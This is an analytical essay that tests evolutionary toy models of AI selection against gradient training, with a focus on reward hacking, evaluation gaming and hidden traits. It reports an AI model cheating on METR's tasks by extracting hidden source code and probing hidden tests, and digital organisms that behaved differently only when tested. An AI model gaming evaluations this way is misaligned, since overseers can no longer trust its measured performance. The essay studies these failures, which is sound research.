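# Testing evolutionary toy models of AI selection against small gradient-training experiments

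## What is compared, and why the comparison is needed

Evolutionary toy models of AI selection are small computer simulations in which a population of abstract AI systems reproduces, and those that score better on a deliberately flawed test leave more copies. The models predict that, over many rounds of selection, traits that exploit the test's flaws will spread and traits the test does not measure will survive. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) presents such a simulation and likens the fine-tuning of language models to mutation. But developers mostly train language models with gradients, which involves no population or offspring, so experiments on gradient-trained networks are needed to determine whether the predictions carry over.

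### Breeding, training, and a method in between

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that replication, variation and selection are enough for evolution in any medium. Their paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collects first-hand stories from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. On a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation, or mutation, means randomly altering some of its elements. Selection means that some copies leave more descendants than others. In engineering work, this is determined by a fitness function, a formula that gives each individual a number, such as how far a simulated robot walks before it falls over. Mutations aren't directed toward a better gait, so the improvement comes entirely from selection.

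Gradient training works on a single neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether nudging each weight up or down would raise the score, and how steeply. The gradient is the list of these slopes. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score. The procedure then repeats on the same network, without making competing copies and discarding the worse ones.

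For language models, the score usually comes from a program that runs code the model wrote or a second model that rates its answer, and backpropagation cannot pass through either. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem by sampling answers from the model, scoring them, and then using backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that DeepSeek introduced. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it. GRPO therefore doesn't need the extra network that PPO, an older method, uses to estimate the expected score. Implementations commonly also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

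For example, suppose the model writes eight answers to a programming problem, and seven score 0 and one scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The update makes the successful answer more likely, whether it solved the problem or passed because of a flaw in the check. If all eight had scored 0, the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

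Evolution strategies (ES) lie between breeding and gradient training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a stripped-down version to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion weights. Each round starts from the current weights, θ. The procedure makes N copies and adds different random noise, εᵢ, to every weight of each copy, scaled by a small number σ. It runs all the copies, scores them, and rescales the scores so that they average zero; call copy i's rescaled score Zᵢ. Then it moves the original weights by

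θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the size of the step. Noise that scored above average pulls the weights toward itself, and noise that scored below average pushes them away. Random variation and scoring of variants come from evolution. Yet no copy survives the round: one network takes a step that blends all of them, much as in gradient training, only without backpropagation. N was just 30 in these experiments. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the same update rule, and both works also trained models with GRPO for comparison.

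Of these methods, reinforcement learning, especially GRPO and PPO, matters most in practice. Even Qiu and colleagues, who want ES to take over some of this work, call reinforcement learning the predominant choice for fine-tuning. A prediction that held for breeding but failed for GRPO would therefore not apply to most of the systems people use.

### The score and what it stands for

A hotel manager wants clean rooms but cannot inspect every corner, so she checks whether the bed is smooth and the bathroom mirror shines, then gives the cleaner a mark out of ten. The manager is the evaluator, meaning whatever assigns the score that decides who stays or what changes. Her mark is the measured score, and the room's actual cleanliness is the true value.

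Suppose a manager marks a cleaner's work against a checklist. If the cleaner polishes the mirror and sweeps the dust under the bed, the mark goes up but the room is just as dirty. This is evaluation gaming, which the AI literature mostly calls reward hacking. The cleaner has also always propped the window open while working, which the checklist doesn't cover. This habit is a hidden trait, because it existed before the marking began and the evaluator does not directly score it. Its retention is the share that remains after a year of marking. The habit may last because nothing affects it, or it may fade if airing the room takes time the cleaner could have spent on the mirror.

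The manager can use her marks in two ways. She can keep the staff with the highest marks and have newcomers copy them with small errors, which is mutation and selection. Or she can keep one cleaner and correct that cleaner's work a little after every inspection, which is closer to gradient training. Both methods use the same checklist, but they may not leave the same amount of dust under the beds.

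### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who works on digital evolution, ran into gaming by accident. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) traces the episode to research published in 2001, and Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe it in full. His digital organisms were self-copying programs that could execute their code faster, and so replicate faster, if they performed certain tasks. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

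Replication rates in the population stayed flat for a while, as he expected. Then they started to climb.

The test failed because it always gave organisms the same inputs, and some had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Such a mutant had a measured replication rate of zero, so it passed, and back in the population it replicated faster than its parent had. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the extra speed afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent, instead of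 relying on the isolated test, and removing in real time any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

Muehlhauser read the case as a small "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well under test and differently once it is free. The behaviour fits that description, but without the planning Bostrom had in mind. Repeated filtering is enough to explain it, because mutants that stopped copying on the test's inputs got through, while faster mutants that kept copying did not.

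So selection can produce behaviour that depends on the test, even in very simple programs and without anyone intending it. This example doesn't show how often that happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection of surprises, and the account of Ofria's organisms doesn't give the number of runs or the share in which the trick appeared. The experiment also didn't use gradient training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later created a similar situation deliberately. In all 100 training runs, an evolution strategy came to behave well only when checked, while three table-based learning methods did not. None of their learners was a gradient-trained network.

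### Flawed evaluators today

Faults of this kind also occur outside old simulations. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit group that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure does not describe how long the model runs.

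The trouble was cheating, which METR defines as improving one's result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of this than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, and the estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts:

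| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same set of attempts by one model thus gave figures more than twentyfold apart, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) described in January in *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and according to the news site The Decoder only five reach sixteen hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several informative long tasks had no data left.

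METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show how the model came to cheat. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often it cheats. The case does show that a skilled evaluator can greatly misjudge a leading model unless someone catches the cheating. A developer who picked models by the 270-hour rule would be rewarding cheating, and so would a training run that used the rule as its reward.

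### The question, and the work so far

A toy model might predict that, under a given flawed test, 40% of a population will end up gaming it, or that half of some hidden trait will remain. The comparison checks whether a small gradient-trained network under the same test shows the same rate of gaming or retention.

There is little doubt that both kinds of search can game an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people who work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes mutations to a program. It reports that reward hacking is common in both reinforcement learning and evolutionary systems. One user's run produced a new kind of list for which "length" no longer had its usual meaning. This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts and includes no rates for comparing the two kinds of search.

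Selection by score does not always increase gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents in which each new version rewrites the software around a language model, and rewrites are kept or dropped according to a score. On 38 test items from a kind of task never used in the selection, the first agent gamed the evaluation in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32%. That is a drop of only about nine cases, from 21 to 12, and the experimenters had designed the selection to limit gaming. The result still goes against the simplest version of the toy models, in which selection by score increases gaming. But the selection changed only the software, not the network's weights, and there was no gradient-trained counterpart for comparison.

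*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a model in which an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the evaluator. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes gradient descent in evolutionary terms, treating noise in the data as mutation, and concludes that, under its assumptions, training favours shortcuts over the features that matter. If that description is right, it is a reason to expect some agreement between selection and gradient descent, but the two still need to be run side by side.

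The closest published work, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), has the more practical aim of forecasting, before a GRPO run, when gaming would take over. Its simulator ignores the network's weights. For each training prompt, it tracks only the shares of correct, hacking and other answers, draws simulated answers according to those shares, and updates the shares by a rule whose coefficients come from real runs. The tests used programming problems with a known flaw in the checking. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, the simulator forecast the step at which at least half the answers would be hacks, for eight unseen training recipes on a model with 4 billion weights. The typical forecast was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between the forecast and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to forecast further runs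 of it was less accurate, with a typical error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

This is encouraging evidence that a simple model can be informative about real training, but it does not yet test the evolutionary models. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to gradient runs and based its update rule on GRPO, whereas an evolutionary toy model has to derive its numbers from mutation and selection alone. They also found that the timing of hacking's takeover depended not only on its initial rate but also on the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate. A toy model whose only inputs are a starting share and a strength of selection cannot account for prompt order, and might mispredict the takeover for that reason alone.

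As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the whole comparison, which has three parts, all under one flawed evaluator: a toy model's prediction fixed in advance, mutation and selection acting on the weights of a small network, and gradient training of that same network. *SimHack* came out only this month, so anyone planning to run the experiment should search again for work up to December 2026.

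## What the evolutionary toy models predict

Making a prediction in advance requires a model with definite rules. Two works from April 2026 provide such models, and neither involves training a network. Eicher's preprint describes a simulation in enough detail to produce numerical predictions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris of University College London, proves theorems about where selection leads after very many generations.

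### Beliefs, marks and copies

In Eicher's simulation, an AI system is a list of 50 "beliefs" taken from a shared pool of 3,000. A belief is any piece of information that affects how the system behaves. Each belief has a signal, a, which is how good it looks to the evaluator, and a value, v, which is how much good it does in the world. Either can be negative. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. The term doesn't imply intention, and the size of the numbers doesn't matter, so a belief with a signal of 0.01 and a value of −0.01 counts the same as one with a signal of 2 and a value of −2. Deceptive beliefs are the simulation's counterpart to evaluation gaming, and their share of all beliefs in the population is the closest it has to a gaming rate.

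In the simpler versions, a and v follow a bivariate normal distribution with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ. The evaluator ranks beliefs exactly by their true value when ρ = 1, and the signal gives no information about that value when ρ = 0.

Each generation begins with a test of 75 or 100 questions. A question activates about a tenth of the beliefs in the pool, at random and with varying strength; write A(b,q) for how strongly question q activates belief b. A model's mark on a question is the average signal of its activated beliefs, weighted by those strengths:

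mark(q) = Σ A(b,q) · a(b) / Σ A(b,q)

Suppose a question activates three of a model's beliefs with strengths 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their signals are 1, 0.4 and −0.6. The mark is the sum of each strength times its signal, 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.22. The model's measured score, f, is its average mark over all the questions that activated at least one belief, and calculating it does not use the values v.

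Next comes selection. The chance that model i becomes the parent of any given child is

P(i) = exp(β · fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · fⱼ)

where β is the selection strength. This formula, known as softmax, turns a gap in scores into a ratio of chances. A model that scores 0.5 is 1.1 times as likely to be a parent as one that scores 0.4 when β = 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β = 15.

A child model either copies its parent exactly (plain inheritance) or copies it with mutation, where each of the child's 50 beliefs has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random belief from the pool. Each run has a population of 300 models and lasts 100 generations, and Eicher usually repeated each setting about 50 times.

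Eicher's simulation has five versions, called levels 0 to 4. Level 0 varies ρ and β one at a time, and level 1 varies them together. Level 2 replaces the single bell curve with three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive. Level 3 adds mutation and a second way for questions to activate beliefs. Level 4 changes the test, for instance by adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Levels 0 to 2 have no mutation, which explains most of their results.

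### Where the deceptive share starts, and where it can go

A population already contains deceptive beliefs before any selection takes place. At ρ = 0 the four combinations of positive or negative signal and positive or negative value are equally common, so a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive. As ρ rises, the two signs agree more often. The general formula is

starting share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

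with the arcsine in radians. At ρ = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, so the formula subtracts 1/12 from 1/4 and gives 0.167. At ρ = 0.8 it gives 0.102.

Selection can at most double the share of deceptive beliefs. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so if selection removed only the beliefs with a negative signal, the same deceptive beliefs would remain among half as many beliefs, and their share would double. Selecting for even higher signals wouldn't increase the share further. At ρ = 0, a belief with a very high signal is no more likely to be deceptive than one with a slightly positive signal, and when ρ is positive, higher signals go with higher values.

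For ρ = 0, Eicher reports a final deceptive share of 0.347. Selection raised the share by about 0.1 from its starting value of 0.25, roughly two fifths of the way to the ceiling of 0.5. As ρ rises, the final share falls steadily and the final true value climbs. The measured score hardly changes, so a developer who watched only the score could not tell a good evaluator from a useless one.

Changing β made very little difference. With ρ at 0.5 and β anywhere from 1 to 15, the final deceptive share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214. This follows from the copying rule. Without mutation, every model in every generation is an exact copy of one of the 300 founders, so selection can only affect which founder's copies take over the population.

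A rough calculation shows how far that takes it. The average of 50 random signals varies from founder to founder with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. The best of 300 founders typically lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it an average signal of about 0.41. Its individual beliefs have therefore shifted toward positive signals, and in part toward positive values too if ρ is above zero. Working out the deceptive share for such a founder gives the third column:

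| ρ | Starting share | Expected share in the best founder | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.102 | 0.11 | 0.205 |

The first two rows come close to Eicher's 0.347 and to the range from 0.190 to 0.214. The calculation also explains why β had no clear effect. Even at β = 1, the best founder is about 1.5 times as likely as an average one to be a parent, and that advantage, compounded over fifteen generations, is more than 400-fold. A hundred generations are therefore plenty for the winner to emerge. Raising β makes the winner emerge sooner, as Eicher observed, but the winner is much the same. With 50 runs per setting, chance alone would move each average by around 0.008, so a spread of 0.024 across six settings is about what we would expect if β had no effect.

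Eicher also stresses that results vary between runs even at ρ = 0.8. Much of that variation comes from the models' small size. The winner has only 50 beliefs, so if 11% of them are deceptive on average, individual runs will often end between about 7% and 16%. Someone who ran such a simulation only once could easily mistake luck in the choice of founder for a result.

### A tripling that is mostly a change of measure

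At Level 2, with a deceptive cluster of size 0.1, the final deceptive share was 0.318. Read as before and after, these figures show deception roughly tripling without any mutation, which seems to be the most alarming finding.

The two numbers measure different things. The first is the size of a cluster. The second counts every belief with negative value and positive signal, whichever cluster it came from. Eicher's configuration files give each cluster's averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for value and 0.3 for signal and no correlation inside a cluster. From these it is possible to work out how many beliefs in each cluster meet the definition of deceptive:

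| Cluster | Average value | Average signal | Share of the cluster that counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.91 |

Almost a third of the neutral cluster is deceptive by this definition, because its values fall on both sides of zero and most of its signals are positive. These deceptive beliefs are in the population from the start.

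The starting deceptive share depends on how the program adjusts the sizes of the three clusters to total 1. The defaults are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and lowering the last, the deceptive cluster, to 0.1 leaves a total of 0.7. If the program scales up all three clusters in proportion, the starting share is 0.30. If it keeps the deceptive cluster at 0.1 and enlarges the other two equally, the starting share is 0.27. The best-founder calculation predicts final shares of 0.31 and 0.27 respectively, so Eicher's 0.318 fits proportional scaling better. If the program does scale the clusters that way, selection raised the deceptive share by about 0.02.

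This means that anyone who uses a prediction from the simulation has to measure the same thing before and after, but it doesn't make the simulation wrong. Someone running a gradient-training experiment could make the same mistake by comparing the share of gaming examples in the starting data with the trained model's gaming rate.

### What mutation adds

Once new beliefs can enter, selection can do more than pick a founder. A child that swaps a low-signal belief for a high-signal one scores better and leaves more copies, and the next generation can improve on it again. At β = 15, the average final score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, a gain of 38%. The score without mutation is again close to the expected score of the best founder, which is about 0.70 with these clusters. The whole gain therefore comes from beliefs that arrived during the run.

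True value didn't improve as the score rose. With mutation, average true value was −0.058 at β = 1 and −0.083 at β = 15. The decline is small, and its direction depends on the choice of clusters. The default pool has an average value of −0.04. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so the test does not distinguish them, and strong selection favours both over the neutral cluster. But the deceptive cluster makes up 0.4 of the pool and the benign cluster only 0.3. With those two clusters alone, in that ratio, the average value would be −0.10. Eicher's results fall between −0.04 and −0.10, moving closer to −0.10 as selection strengthens.

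With a benign cluster of 0.5 and a deceptive one of 0.2, the same selection would instead push the average value up, from 0.24 toward 0.30. The dynamics alone therefore predict only that harder selection favours whatever the test rewards. Whether true value rises or falls depends on the mix of beliefs behind those rewards. Testing this part of the model in a network requires knowing how common gaming solutions are compared with honest ones that score equally well.

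Level 3 also changes how questions activate beliefs. Each belief and each question gets a random list of 16 numbers, and the more alike the two lists are, the more strongly the question activates the belief. Related beliefs therefore tend to activate together. On its own, this change barely affected the score (0.712 at β = 15), but together with mutation it produced the highest score, 0.992. Eicher suggests that beliefs with poor signals could now spread alongside better ones, as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful gene on the same chromosome.

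That explanation is plausible, although Eicher did not track individual beliefs to confirm it. Some harmful beliefs must ride along with good ones even without similarity, because a child copies its parent's whole list. A harmful belief with a weak signal survives if the other 49 are good enough.

### Traits the test misses

The same copying rule leads to a prediction about hidden traits. Eicher didn't measure retention, and the prediction would apply to almost no beliefs in the standard test. Each of the 100 questions activates a tenth of the pool, so a belief has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of never being activated. Nearly every belief therefore contributes to the score, although its value stays hidden. The rules still determine what would happen to a belief that no question activated.

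If all 300 founders carry such a belief and there is no mutation, every later model has it too, so its retention is 100%. With a mutation rate of 1%, each copy has a 99% chance of inheriting it. Losing the belief doesn't change a model's score, so selection neither protects nor removes it. After 100 generations, the chance that a surviving model still has it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, regardless of β.

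β does affect how much retention varies between runs. Under strong selection, the final models in a run share a recent ancestor, so most of them tend to have kept the trait or most tend to have lost it. Averaged over many runs, retention would still be close to 37%.

A scored belief with a strong positive signal should last longer than an unscored one, because models that lose it usually fall behind. A belief with a negative signal should disappear sooner, since almost any replacement is an improvement. The 37% figure cannot carry over to a network, where "losing a belief" has no exact equivalent, but the general pattern can. How fast neutral traits fade should depend on how much the weights change at random, and much less on how strongly the score counts.

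### Changing the test during the run

In level 4, Eicher compared six altered scenarios with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation, using 53 runs of each. Permutation tests shuffled the labels on the runs 10,000 times to estimate how often a difference as large as the observed one would occur by chance. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of comparisons, because making more comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a large difference by chance.

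| Scenario | Outcome | Change from baseline | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Measured score | +0.150 | below 0.001 |
| Overlapping questions | Measured score | +0.137 | below 0.001 |
| Altered coverage | Measured score | +0.005 | 0.470 |
| Questions added against common deceptive beliefs | Measured score | +0.010 | 0.104 |
| Same | True value | −0.060 | 0.017 |
| Evaluator that improves over time | Measured score | −0.101 | below 0.001 |
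| Same | True value | +0.048 | 0.059 |
| Same | Deceptive share | −0.044 | 0.008 |
| Mutation, added questions and improving evaluator combined | Measured score | −0.006 | 0.554 |
| Same | True value | +0.122 | below 0.001 |
| Same | Deceptive share | −0.087 | below 0.001 |

The p-values indicate only whether a difference between two sets of simulated runs is more than luck, and anyone can make them smaller by running the simulation more times. They don't measure how well the simulation matches real training.

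Adding questions against deceptive beliefs made things slightly worse. Eicher suggests that the new questions may disrupt the population before it adapts. The timing may also matter. In the configuration files, β is 5 and questions are added every 15 generations. At that selection strength, copies of a few top founders should dominate after about ten generations. The new questions then have little variety to act on, and without mutation no more will appear.

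The improving evaluator gradually raises the correlation between signal and value. This lowered the deceptive share and probably raised true value, although the second result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The measured score fell by 0.101, which Eicher describes as an economic cost. Part of that fall is surely due to stricter marking, which lowers the score without reducing true value.

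Eicher's main conclusion is that only the combined scenario reduced deception and raised true value without lowering the score, which Eicher calls an "emergent synergy". Mutation supplies variety, the new questions add selection pressure against known problems, and the better evaluator directs that pressure correctly. This mechanism makes sense, but Eicher acknowledges not testing the changes in pairs, so mutation plus a better evaluator might do just as well without the new questions.

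A second difficulty is that the configuration files give the combined scenario stronger settings than the separate ones. Its evaluator has a target correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9 and improves every 18 generations instead of every 20. New questions arrive every 12 generations instead of every 15, and the test also uses the altered coverage. If the reported runs used these settings, some of the apparent synergy may come from a better evaluator. A fair test would keep every setting the same and switch the three changes on and off in all eight combinations.

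### Harris's tree of designs

Mutation in Eicher's model swaps one belief at random. Harris objects that an AI designing its own successor would not change it this way. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while a redesigned AI might have little in common with its parent after a single generation. Harris therefore replaces mutation with a directed tree, in which each program branches into its possible successors and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

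Two things govern how the population moves through the tree. Q(n,m) is the probability that program m, if it designs a successor at all, designs program n. Humans don't control it, because it follows from what the program does when it runs. The fitness f(m) is the amount of computing resources that humans give to the descendants of m, and this they do control. If y(m,t) is how much of program m exists in generation t, then

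y(n,t+1) = Σₘ Q(n,m) · f(m) · y(m,t)

Dividing by the total gives each program's share of the population. This is an idealised population without random losses, so there is no drift.

Fitness need not rise in this model. In a tree with a single branch, every program designs exactly one successor, so there are no alternatives to select between. If each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls in every generation. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

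Biology offers another way for the highest score to lose. In a review of the standard theory, Harris considers a bell-shaped peak of fitness in a space with d dimensions, where each offspring lands a random distance from its parent. A population on a tall, narrow peak keeps losing offspring over the edge, so its growth factor is lower than the height of the peak:

growth factor = peak height · [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

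Here ν is the squared ratio of mutation size to peak width. With 100 dimensions and mutations a tenth as wide as the peak, the growth factor is less than 1% of the peak's height. Selection would favor a peak ten times as wide even if it were only a fiftieth as high. Even a small network has far more than 100 weights, so this effect could matter a good deal when mutation acts directly on weights.

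To guarantee that selection finds the best design, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can only produce identical copies. If the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit, and almost the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to it.

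The proof uses a threshold just below the limit. At least one locked line lies above the threshold and grows by more than the threshold in every generation. Everything outside the high-fitness locked lines grows by at most the threshold, because any unlocked program above it keeps losing a share η of its offspring to a locked line. A small difference in growth is enough because it compounds. A line with a fitness of 0.9 gains on one with 0.8 by a factor of about 10 in 20 generations and about 360 in 50.

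Average fitness can go up and down forever under the weaker condition that each program has a probability η of producing some offspring at least as fit as itself. Harris's convergence theorem covers the runs of Eicher's simulation without mutation, where every child is a locked copy and the population ends up with roughly the best founder. It doesn't cover the runs with a 1% mutation rate. About 60% of children in those runs are exact copies, but none is locked because their own children can still mutate.

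The theorem matters for AI deception because of what happens when fitness has two sources. Harris lets each program have a capability c and a deception strategy d, and adds up what they earn:

f(c,d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Capability and deception also evolve independently, meaning that a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population then converges to the maximum of both. For example, if capability can earn at most 5 points and deception at most 2, the highest possible total is 7, which requires both maxima. Since average fitness has to converge to 7, the average capability score must converge to 5 and the average deception score to 2.

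The result depends on the assumption that every combination of deception and capability is available. If each point earned by deception lowered capability by 1.5 points, a program with the full 2 points of deception would score 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, and an honest one would score 5. The same selection would then remove deception entirely. Real gaming may or may not reduce capability. Hard-coding the answers to known tests may take no skill away from a programming model, but a network with few weights might lose some of its ability to solve problems if it has to store those answers.

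Harris uses the theorem to suggest that basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as benchmark results, would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though reward hacking could remain. For small experiments with a flawed automatic check, reward hacking matters more than the deception of human evaluators. The proof doesn't require a human judge, and it applies equally to any trait that raises the score without changing capability, including exploiting a bug.

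Harris acknowledges several limits of the theory. AIs in the model don't communicate or react to each other, and no design can combine parts of two earlier ones. The theorems also describe what happens as time goes to infinity, without predicting how long it takes, so a training run that stops before gaming reaches its maximum doesn't contradict them.

### Six predictions to test

To test these predictions in a network, an experimenter needs measurable counterparts to the models' abstract quantities. *value dynamics*, a LessWrong post about fine-tuning language models on answers that a judge selects, names three: how much the candidate answers vary, what the judge favours, and how the model changes in response. These are based partly on the Price equation, a formula for how selection changes the average of a trait.

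The six predictions below use gaming rate, true value and retention as outcomes. Some result from copying and selection. Others follow almost directly from the modeller's assumptions, so confirming them in a network would be weak evidence that evolution is a good description of training.

1. **A better evaluator leads to less gaming.** As ρ rises, the final gaming rate falls. This is mostly built in by assumption, because the starting share of deceptive beliefs already falls from 0.25 at ρ = 0 to 0.10 at ρ = 0.8, before selection has done anything.

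2. **A fixed, flawed test raises the gaming rate above where it started, and by less when ρ is higher.** The dynamics produce this. Without mutation, the expected rise in Eicher's setup is about 0.08 at ρ = 0, 0.03 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.8. The ceiling on the rise is built in by the choice of distribution.

3. **Without new variation, stronger selection changes the speed and hardly affects the outcome.** The dynamics produce this too: selection can only pick from the founders, and even weak selection has time to find the best. An experiment would have to give every selection strength enough time to settle before comparing outcomes.

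4. **With new variation, stronger selection raises the measured score further, and true value doesn't keep up.** The rise in the score comes from the dynamics. Whether true value falls, stays level or rises more slowly is built in through the supply of gaming and honest solutions, so an experimenter has to measure that supply first.

5. **If gaming and capability each add to the score and don't get in each other's way, both rise to their limits.** This is built in by assumption, since it follows from additivity and independence once selection reliably finds the highest score. The informative experiment is one in which gaming has a cost in capability: above some cost, gaming should disappear.

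6. **A neutral hidden trait fades at a rate set by random change and unaffected by selection strength, while linked traits last longer and penalised traits disappear sooner.** The dynamics of copying produce this. In Eicher's setup the expected retention of a neutral trait is 37% after 100 generations with mutation and 100% without it.

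## When mutation and selection act like gradient descent, and when they do not

The six predictions come from models that contain no neural network. Whether they should hold for a gradient-trained network is partly a mathematical question, because under certain conditions mutation and selection change a network's weights in the same way as gradient training. Outside those conditions, the two processes can differ in how fast gaming spreads, how much of it there is at the end, and what happens to traits that don't affect the score.

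### Mutating a single network

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses about the simplest evolutionary procedure possible, which uses one network instead of a population. Each step adds independent random noise, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every weight, then keeps or undoes the change depending on the loss, U, which measures error (a lower loss is a higher score). The procedure always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that raises it by ΔU with probability exp(−β · ΔU). Physicists call this the Metropolis rule. β is again the selection strength: at β = 0 the procedure keeps every mutation, and at high β it rejects almost all harmful ones.

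The derivation starts from small mutations, for which the loss changes almost in a straight line. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i and εᵢ is the noise added to that weight, then ΔU ≈ Σ gᵢεᵢ. Every mutation has a mirror image that is equally likely, with all the signs reversed. One of the pair lowers the loss and always gets through. The other raises it and gets through with probability of about 1 − β · ΔU. If both always got through, they would cancel out on average. The occasional rejection of the harmful one leaves a small average movement downhill. Averaging over all pairs gives

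average change in weight i per step = −(βσ²/2) · gᵢ

On average, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The factor of 1/2 appears because the rule can reject only one member of each pair. The other weights' slopes drop out because their noise is independent of the noise in weight i. Each weight also moves randomly around this average, with a variance of σ² per step, independently from one step to the next (white noise).

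Suppose β = 10, σ = 0.01 and the slope is 2. The average movement is 0.001 per step, but the random movement is typically 0.01, ten times as large. After 100 steps, the average and random movements are both about 0.1. After 10,000 steps, if the slope stayed the same, the weight would have moved 10 units downhill, give or take 1. The process therefore comes to match gradient descent over many steps or many runs.

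At β = ∞ the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, however slightly, and the formula changes to

average change in weight i per step = −(σ/√(2π)) · gᵢ/|g|

where |g| is the length of the whole gradient. The direction is still that of gradient descent, but the size of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The random part has half its former variance, because the procedure rejects half of all mutations.

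Whitelam and colleagues tested the formulas on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. With 90 weights and β = ∞, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights also followed it closely. With β = 1,000, single runs did not much resemble gradient descent, but their average still matched it approximately.

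Averages can hide gaming, though. If half the runs end in an honest solution and half in a gaming one, a network with the average weights may do neither. The average weights follow the slope of the loss averaged across runs, which equals the slope at the average weights only if the runs stay close together or the loss is quadratic. Experimenters should therefore compare the spread of outcomes as well as the mean.

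The proof also doesn't cover mutations so large that the loss curves noticeably over the step, populations whose members interact, or changes to the network's architecture, all of which are common in evolution. It doesn't apply to Eicher's simulation for two reasons: a mutation there replaces a whole belief, and 300 models compete for places in the next generation. The proof also assumes that the same weights always have the same loss. But a language model's score depends on which answers it happens to sample, so a lucky sample can get a harmful mutation accepted.

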